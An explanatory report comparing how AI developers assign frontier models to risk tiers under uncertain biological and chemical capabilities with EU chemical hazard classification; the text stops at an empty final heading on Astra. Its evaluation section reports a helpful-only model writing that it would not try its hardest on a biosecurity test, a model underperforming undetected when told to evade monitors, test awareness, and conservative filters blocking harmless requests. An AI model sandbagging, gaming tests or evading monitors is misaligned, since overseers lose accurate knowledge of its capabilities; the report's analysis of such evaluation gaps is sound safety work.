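# Assigning AI models to risk tiers when dangerous capabilities are uncertain: what chemical classification can teach

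## What does it mean to put a model or a chemical in a risk tier?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, sort them into risk tiers that determine which protections apply to each model: how hard the company works to block dangerous requests, who may use the model, and how closely the company guards the underlying files. The company has to decide on these protections before it releases the model, and sometimes during training, often without being sure how dangerous the model is. Tests may show that a model answers virology questions well without showing whether it could help an amateur make a weapon, and the release date may come before anyone has answered that question.

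Over several decades, chemical regulators have written detailed rules for this situation. A solvent supplier, for example, must decide what warning to print on the drum even if no one has run a full set of cancer studies on the solvent.

For an AI model, the line between tiers is usually a capability threshold. This is a described ability, such as significantly helping a novice make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger protections once a model has it. In a false positive, the developer treats a model as having crossed the threshold when it lacks the ability, and burdens users and itself with unnecessary protections. In a false negative, the developer leaves a model in the lower tier when it has the ability, and releases a dangerous model with weak protections. A chemical supplier can make the same two mistakes with a warning label. AI developers also use "false positive" for a harmless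 request that a filter blocks, as Anthropic does in explaining the protections on its model Claude Opus 4. The filter can make that error even when the model is in the right tier.

### The company frameworks

Three developers' frameworks come up often in discussions of tiers, and each uses its own terms. Anthropic uses the term AI Safety Level (ASL), which once covered both models and their protections. Since October 2024 it has meant only the protections, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-2 is the baseline set of protections, and ASL-3 is a stricter set. The policy separately lists the abilities that call for more protection. The current version has four: help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), help with novel ones (CB-2), the potential for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation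 of research.

Anthropic has also loosened the link between capability thresholds and controls. It found fixed lists of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid", and now describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. These descriptions are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic sets out its own plans separately and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Reaching a threshold therefore has less definite consequences than it did under earlier versions of the policy.

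OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, across three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that another revision was under way.

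Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. Google also sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level, leaving time for a closer look.

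The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how far the definitions overlap.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: the model stands in for scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
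| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole process without people | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Tracked: help for actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Critical: help for the same actors, with additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

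Anthropic and OpenAI separate their risk levels mainly by whom the model helps and whether the weapon is new, while Google separates its levels by the size of the harm. So the same model could plausibly exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

The last column concerns uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than without it. The baseline for "without it" needs to be fixed, because a company that compared each new model only with last year's might find a small improvement every time and never see a threshold crossed, even if the total improvement were large. All three developers avoid this by making at least some of their comparisons against a fixed point in the past.

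### What a higher tier changes

For most users, the visible difference is in what the model will answer. Under ASL-3, Anthropic runs classifiers alongside the main model. These programs, trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They are meant to prevent extended, start-to-finish help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not to hide isolated facts that anyone could look up. Their main target is the "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting past the safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic also monitors exchanges after the fact and pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities.

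Limits on access work together with the filters. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask what a filter would block, so Anthropic's plan includes exemptions for trusted users. When it first described this system in 2024, Anthropic proposed to vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. OpenAI also lists trust-based access as a possible safeguard. The argument for safety then depends more on who the users are and less on what the model refuses.

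None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the thief can then run the model with no filter. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits the rate at which data can leave its secure systems. Because the weight files are so large, the company aims to make copying them slow enough that it would notice the theft before it was complete. Google grades its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends "Security level 2+" for its critical level in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

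A tier can also determine when safeguards must be in place. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and security controls during development. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release, and its written rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that tier. Moving from High to Critical therefore changes much more for the company than the labels suggest.

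### How chemicals get their classifications

The common reference for classifying chemicals is the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals, or GHS, which the United Nations first published in 2003. Before then, the same substance could carry a poison warning in one country and a milder warning, or none, in another. The GHS has no legal force of its own. Governments write it into their own law and may leave parts out. The European Union adopted it through Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging, usually called the CLP Regulation.

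CLP assigns a substance to a hazard class and then to a category within that class. The class names the kind of harm, such as flammable liquid, acute toxicity, carcinogenicity or danger to aquatic life, and a substance can belong to many classes at once. The category usually grades severity. For acute toxicity by mouth, the category is usually based on the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A substance falls in Category 1 if that dose is 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, and the scale runs to Category 4, which ends at 2,000 milligrams per kilogram.

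Carcinogenicity categories instead grade the strength of the evidence. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in humans, largely from human studies. Category 1B is for substances presumed to do so, largely from animal studies, and Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens. A weak carcinogen with excellent human data can therefore be in a higher category than a potent one that nobody has studied well. The company frameworks have no equivalent. Their High and Critical tiers grade a model's capability, and the label does not record how sure the company was.

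Suppliers do most chemical classification themselves, which is called self-classification. A manufacturer or importer must gather the available information on a substance, compare it with the criteria and classify the substance before putting it on the market. For some substances, mainly those with the most serious hazards, the EU sets a harmonised classification that every supplier must use. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency gives an opinion on each proposed classification, and the European Commission decides. AI developers are more like self-classifying suppliers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement on a risk assessment.

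Benzene, an industrial raw material found in crude oil, has a harmonised classification as a Category 2 flammable liquid and a Category 1A carcinogen, among other classes. It is in Category 1A because studies of exposed workers linked it to leukaemia. A drum of benzene must carry the signal word "Danger", the matching pictograms, and set phrases such as "May cause cancer". Other laws impose further duties based on the same classification. Employers must replace a Category 1A or 1B carcinogen where that is technically possible, and otherwise keep workers' exposure as low as they can. The EU also bans the sale of benzene to the general public, though it allows a small amount in petrol.

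### Hazard and risk

The exception for petrol depends on a distinction used throughout chemical regulation. A hazard is a substance's inherent capacity to do harm. Risk is the likelihood and extent of harm in actual circumstances, so it also depends on exposure. Benzene in a sealed refinery pipe and benzene in an open tray have the same classification, because classification under CLP depends only on hazard. The risks are very different, and regulators deal with them after classification through workplace limits, bans on particular uses and exemptions.

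For AI models, capability takes the place of hazard, and exposure depends on who can reach the model and through what safeguards. Google's process uses nearly the same split. It first assesses "inherent risk", which is what the model could contribute to without mitigations, and later the "residual risk" that remains once they are in place. A chemist would call most of the first assessment a hazard assessment. The distinction also explains how a reviewer can agree with a company about the level of risk and still question the model's tier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

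The developers separate the two ideas less strictly than CLP does. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one job and not in another. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research requires that someone has already used the model to speed up progress. Google also considers what other public models offer when it judges whether residual risk is acceptable, and OpenAI allows itself, under stated conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Under CLP, a supplier must label benzene as a carcinogen regardless of how much of it other firms sell.

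So whether a model or chemical has caused harm is a poor test of whether its tier was right. A model with a dangerous ability may run behind good filters for years without hurting anyone, and its high tier would still be correct, just as a carcinogen label is correct on a drum that nobody opens.

### Precaution and finding

Precaution here means acting on a plausible danger before there is proof of it. A developer that assesses a model against a capability threshold may find that the model has the capability, rule the capability out by showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold, or be unable to do either. If the developer applies the higher tier in the third case, it has made a precautionary designation.

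OpenAI has made both kinds of statement about one model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and it tightened its controls. It did not make a finding until September 1, when it reported in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold.

A finding that a model has a dangerous capability and a precautionary designation may lead to similar protections, but different evidence would overturn them. A finding no longer holds if the evidence for it turns out to be bad, while a precautionary designation can rest on very little evidence until someone rules out the capability. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it, the company noted that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded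 that the model was below the threshold. If it had reached that conclusion, the original designation would have been a false positive about the model's ability, but it could still have been a sensible decision given what the company knew at the time.

Saying that a model's dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" is a weaker claim than calling a chemical a suspected carcinogen. Category 2, which covers suspected carcinogens, requires some positive evidence of cancer from human or animal studies, though too little for Category 1. "Cannot rule out" may be based on alarming test results, or only on tests too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one, and readers cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

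Some thresholds include uncertainty in their definition. Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers models that can notice how they are being used and evade basic oversight, to the point where "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model reaches that level when this doubt is justified, and the extra assessments then begin even if no one has shown that the model would undermine human control.

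## Why do tests leave doubt about a model's dangerous capabilities?

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has usually run many tests. In biology, these range from exam questions, which a model can answer quickly, to laboratory trials that last for months. But companies typically have only a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the release plan (METR, 2026), so the decision about a model's tier depends mostly on the faster tests.

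### Benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology experiments, and many of its questions include an image. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (June 2026).

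Benchmark results are the easiest evidence to compare over time because developers can run the same questions on every new model. Epoch AI argued that a model that does badly on these questions probably adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Some questions also test skills an attacker wouldn't need. For example, one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, tests whether a model can find errors deliberately added to public protocols, but an attacker could read the correct versions.

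Anthropic has added harder tests, including one it runs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unspecified experiment, and must predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that score highly. The sequences are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The comparison group is 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours each. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts was above the 90th percentile of this group at prediction and above the 75th at design. Anthropic still calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an indicator that a model can design novel sequences, and such design is only an early step in the projects Anthropic worries about.

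### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming gets closer to a real project. Specialists work through the stages of a task with the model, looking for dangerous help, and rate how much that help adds. They can notice strengths and failures that no marking scheme anticipated. Several of the people who tested Mythos 5 credited it with design help that "few people could provide on demand". They also found that it invented citations and data, and presented optimistic plans that it withdrew under questioning. Sometimes it noticed a flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway.

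These ratings are opinions about what the model contributed. A red-teamer who knows the field has to imagine how far a less expert person would have got without help. The red-teamers also graded the feasibility of scenarios they had guided the model to produce. Anthropic could not check before launch whether any of the biological designs would work.

The exercise that gave Anthropic its strongest sign of a CB-2 capability had a harmless goal, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Three of these pairs had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, which suggested to Anthropic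 that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the advantage would have been without it. With only three pairs on each side, one or two strong pairs could also explain the ranking.

Small numbers were also a problem with the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that it had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed that it probably fell short, but they found that the conclusion depended heavily on subjective ratings from a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Independent assessment is more valuable when the developer's own relies largely on judgement, and the reviewers objected that Anthropic had reported none of the model's chemical and biological abilities,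 although it had given outsiders a similar version to test for other risks.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who use the model with people who don't, rather than relying on an expert's guess about how much the model helps. In the chemical trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, all working alone. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, mostly at a moderate level. But with only three chemists in that group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could shift the comparison substantially, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

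The biological trial had five three-person teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing found critical gaps in all their plans. Anthropic described no comparison group for this trial, so the reported uplift is the teams' own estimate. The gaps are firmer evidence that these teams fell short, but they don't show what a team with more time might do.

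Researchers outside the companies have run larger trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted. This is good evidence that models help beginners answer hard questions. However, the ten people who did the written tasks worked on them over two months, and no participant had to handle living cells.

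### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

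The main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. One was cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |

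A ratio above 1 favours the models. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the models' favour if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. For the three core tasks together, the P value was 0.759.

The results in the first row don't show that the models failed to help, because they are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they expected. They calculated afterwards that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

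A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference. To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter.

The other results point to a modest benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the true factor was above 1. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so a very large effect is unlikely for these models and users. The researchers devised the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose beforehand. They also noted that there is no agreement on how much novice uplift is meaningful. Without that agreement, even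 a precise estimate would not settle whether a model had reached CB-1.

The trial still gave people a reason to revise their estimates. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. After respondents saw the results and each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

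By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were out of date. Participants began with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. METR, which had a researcher working on the trial, counted four frontier models launched during it. The project took a four-person team more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

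METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. This assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested. It would not help with an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. Passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the work was finished.

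Failing a test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even if passing it is only weak evidence that the model has the ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could significantly help a novice. Of the models with that ability, 99% would pass a certain benchmark, but so would 80% of the models without it. If the developer's model fails, the probability that it has the ability drops to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 24%. METR notes that, until recently, companies could point to models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risk. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies usually get the less informative result, a pass.

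Better tests would reduce the doubt about a model's dangerous capabilities, but might not remove it. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that dangerous biological capability is more likely to emerge along a spectrum of uplift than at a single clear line. In a cyberattack, the model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and operate inside the target system, so testers can watch the whole sequence. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and work with them, and a model may help a great deal with some of this and hardly at all with the rest.

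SecureBio also wants evaluators to run standard tests in the same configuration on every developer's models, so that a given score means the same thing for each model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests, apart from public benchmarks that most models had already mastered. It also complained that companies published too little about their private tests to interpret the results. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%. Readers could not tell what that score would mean because Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

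### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Every result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If testers make little effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing out the models' full ability. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out why an experiment was failing.

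METR points out that a trial of this kind measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. That skill may improve after release as people learn what the model can do and build tools around it, so a trial can understate the danger. A trial can also overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, both of which an attacker would have to find.

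The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that the RNA test had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic had allowed the model a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, at a cost of about $50. The people in the comparison group had two or three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 also suggest that the standard set-up leaves some ability unused. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except the overall prediction score when Anthropic gave it more time, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts. Anthropic made all three changes at once, so the extra computing budget may not have caused the improvement.

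A model may also hold back on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, so that ordinary refusals don't lower the scores. Anthropic then had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, look for signs of holding back in 2,440 test transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the nine that stood out. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but then did the work. In two, it wrote that it did not intend to try its hardest on a biosecurity task. Anthropic accepts that this adds some uncertainty but doubts that it changed the overall conclusions, partly because some of the most important evidence came from harmless tasks. The check would have been less likely to catch a model that did slightly worse without writing down a reason.

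Models can often distinguish tests from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked, could do so with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Recognising a test doesn't always lower a model's score. In one biology transcript, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 recognised a probable test and gave that as part of its reason for helping. Anthropic measured this awareness in three ways, but the results agreed only weakly, so the company cannot say with much confidence how often the model recognises a test or what difference that makes.

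OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so without instruction. But if a model with that ability did choose to underperform, testers reading its written reasoning might not notice.

### Conclusions carried over from a stronger model

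A developer can skip much of the slow testing if it has already assessed a more capable model. If the stronger model is below a threshold, a model that is weaker in every relevant respect must be below it too. Anthropic used this argument for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were both weaker than Mythos Preview. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also summarised the Opus 4.7 release decision as finding no substantial difference from the older Opus 4.6 on any key risk. The method resembles read-across, in which a chemical regulator uses test results from one substance to predict the properties of a similar one.

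For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no red-teaming or uplift trials. The comparison was less tidy than the argument requires. On nine general life-science tasks, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, tied on one and did better on one. It also came out ahead on two of the risk tests:

- On a test of evading the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, the grading script gave Opus 4.8 credit for seven of ten targets and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.
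- On the RNA task, Opus 4.8 was slightly better at predicting scores across all the sequences, at 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic added a measure for the top 5% of sequences, which are the ones a researcher would actually develop, and there Opus 4.8 scored -0.029 against 0.214.

Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic looked for them after seeing results that cast doubt on its conclusion. A developer that checks only surprising results will tend to keep the conclusion it started with.

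The definition of CB-2 had also changed. Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview against an earlier version, which covered significant help towards weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. By the time of Opus 4.8, the definition was about replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic regards this change as a clarification and believes its earlier arguments still hold. Its conclusion about Opus 4.8 depends on those arguments holding under the new wording.

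The argument applies only to models that are no more capable than one already assessed. Mythos 5 was more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, so the finding that Mythos Preview was below CB-2 did not show that Mythos 5 was too. Anthropic went back to red-teaming and human trials. It concluded that Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, mainly because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and strategic judgement, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

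A developer can then rely on that uncertain conclusion when it assesses its next model. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it offers to the public with extra safeguards, and again treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. If the small group of experts who assessed Mythos 5 was wrong, any later model that Anthropic clears by comparison with Mythos 5 could also be in the wrong tier.

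## What have developers done when they could not rule a capability out?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to choose tiers for models that their tests could not clearly place above or below a threshold. They usually added protections, but they differed over how much evidence they wanted first and whether adding protections also moved a model to a higher tier.

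### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then called CBRN-3. That threshold concerned the same kind of help to people with basic technical training as CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for models that had reached a threshold, and also for models if the company had "not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had to establish that a model belonged in the lower tier before applying weaker protections. A model just under the threshold did not qualify for them, and neither did a model that Anthropic had not finished testing.

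Anthropic had largely chosen the tier before the results were in. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to qualify for ASL-2 but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed it. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it wanted to start refining them early.

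Anthropic justified the decision by comparing Opus 4 with other models. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and its behaviour in expert red-teaming was more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at about the same time, improved less and in Anthropic's view did not approach the threshold. These comparisons are good evidence that Opus 4 had moved closer to the threshold, but they provide little evidence of how far below it the model still was, which Anthropic had to determine under the rule.

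The policy also required Anthropic to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 before releasing a model under ASL-3, and the company determined that Opus 4 did not need it. The threshold that prompted the new protections covered several kinds of weapons, but at launch the real-time classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other kinds.

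### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices the meaningful help that defines High in biology. OpenAI still treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

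The test results pointed in different directions:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. But every model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it did better than the earlier models but worse than the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates.
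- On questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, it beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates (63%) but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison was biased against o3 because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed. In other tests, the product apparently changed partway through and began answering after one short step of reasoning, which lowered its scores.

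OpenAI also asked seven experts to use the model for three to five hours each. They rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's, but thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement. Some of its errors could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Taken alone, this looks more like evidence that the model was below High.

OpenAI chose the higher tier because of cumulative progress. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of improvements that each look minor can together move a model over the threshold. Because OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, the total improvement counts, not just the latest step. But this reasoning doesn't show which step crosses the threshold, so a developer who accepts it has to pick a point somewhat arbitrarily. OpenAI did not apply the same caution to cybersecurity, where ChatGPT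 agent performed about as well as o3 and OpenAI placed it below High.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which included both Opus 4 and o3, was probably the best chance to learn whether these precautionary designations were necessary, but its results were too imprecise to settle the question for either company.

### Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a formal category for models that may have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Once a model meets an alert threshold, the company decides whether it has reached the CCL, allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests and of its assumptions about attackers. If the company still can't tell, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly.

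An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, met the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not.

Gemini 3 Pro did not meet that alert threshold. Experts who red-teamed it found that it offered little beyond what an attacker could find on the web, apart from saving time. Its answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail a group with low to medium resources would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial, although the participants had used an older Gemini model. It still decided to keep its mitigations in this area.

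Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro further from the threshold than Deep Think, but it is hard to know how much of this change was due to the models. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about planning DNA cloning, and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind revised its framework to focus more on the additional harm it expected in the real world and less on capability in isolation.

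In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level, and it also continued its mitigations for cybersecurity.

### Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic was applying two standards of proof to Mythos 5. For help with known weapons, it wrote that the evidence would lead it to classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For help with novel weapons, it asked whether the model crossed the CB-2 threshold, and judged that it did not. It called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, placed Mythos 5 "near the border", and thought that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

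Anthropic's evidence for CB-2 included the crop-disease exercise, in which most of the generalists outdid the specialists, and a test with 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The models had to predict which variants would assemble into a working shell. Several earlier Claude models did worse when Anthropic supplied data from a different type of the virus, apparently because the data misled them. Mythos 5 did not do worse, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several red-teamers also reported that Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

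Anthropic weighed this against the model's lack of new ideas and its poor strategic judgement, which included overlooking how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic added that, in its experience, models do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise. These are sensible reasons to discount the test results, but they matter less for the kind of well-resourced team CB-2 describes, which could hire people with that expertise.

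Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The outcome was "not crossed", but the company still added classifiers that cut off access to advanced biological research in Fable 5, the public version. Requests that trigger the classifiers go to an older Opus model instead. Vetted researchers could apply for access to the full abilities.

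Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security controls. It acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. The extra caution therefore mainly affected ordinary users and did much less to stop the attackers most able to use the model to develop a novel weapon.

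The new filters also blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that all the safeguards together, not only those for biology, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

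### Astra, August and September 2026

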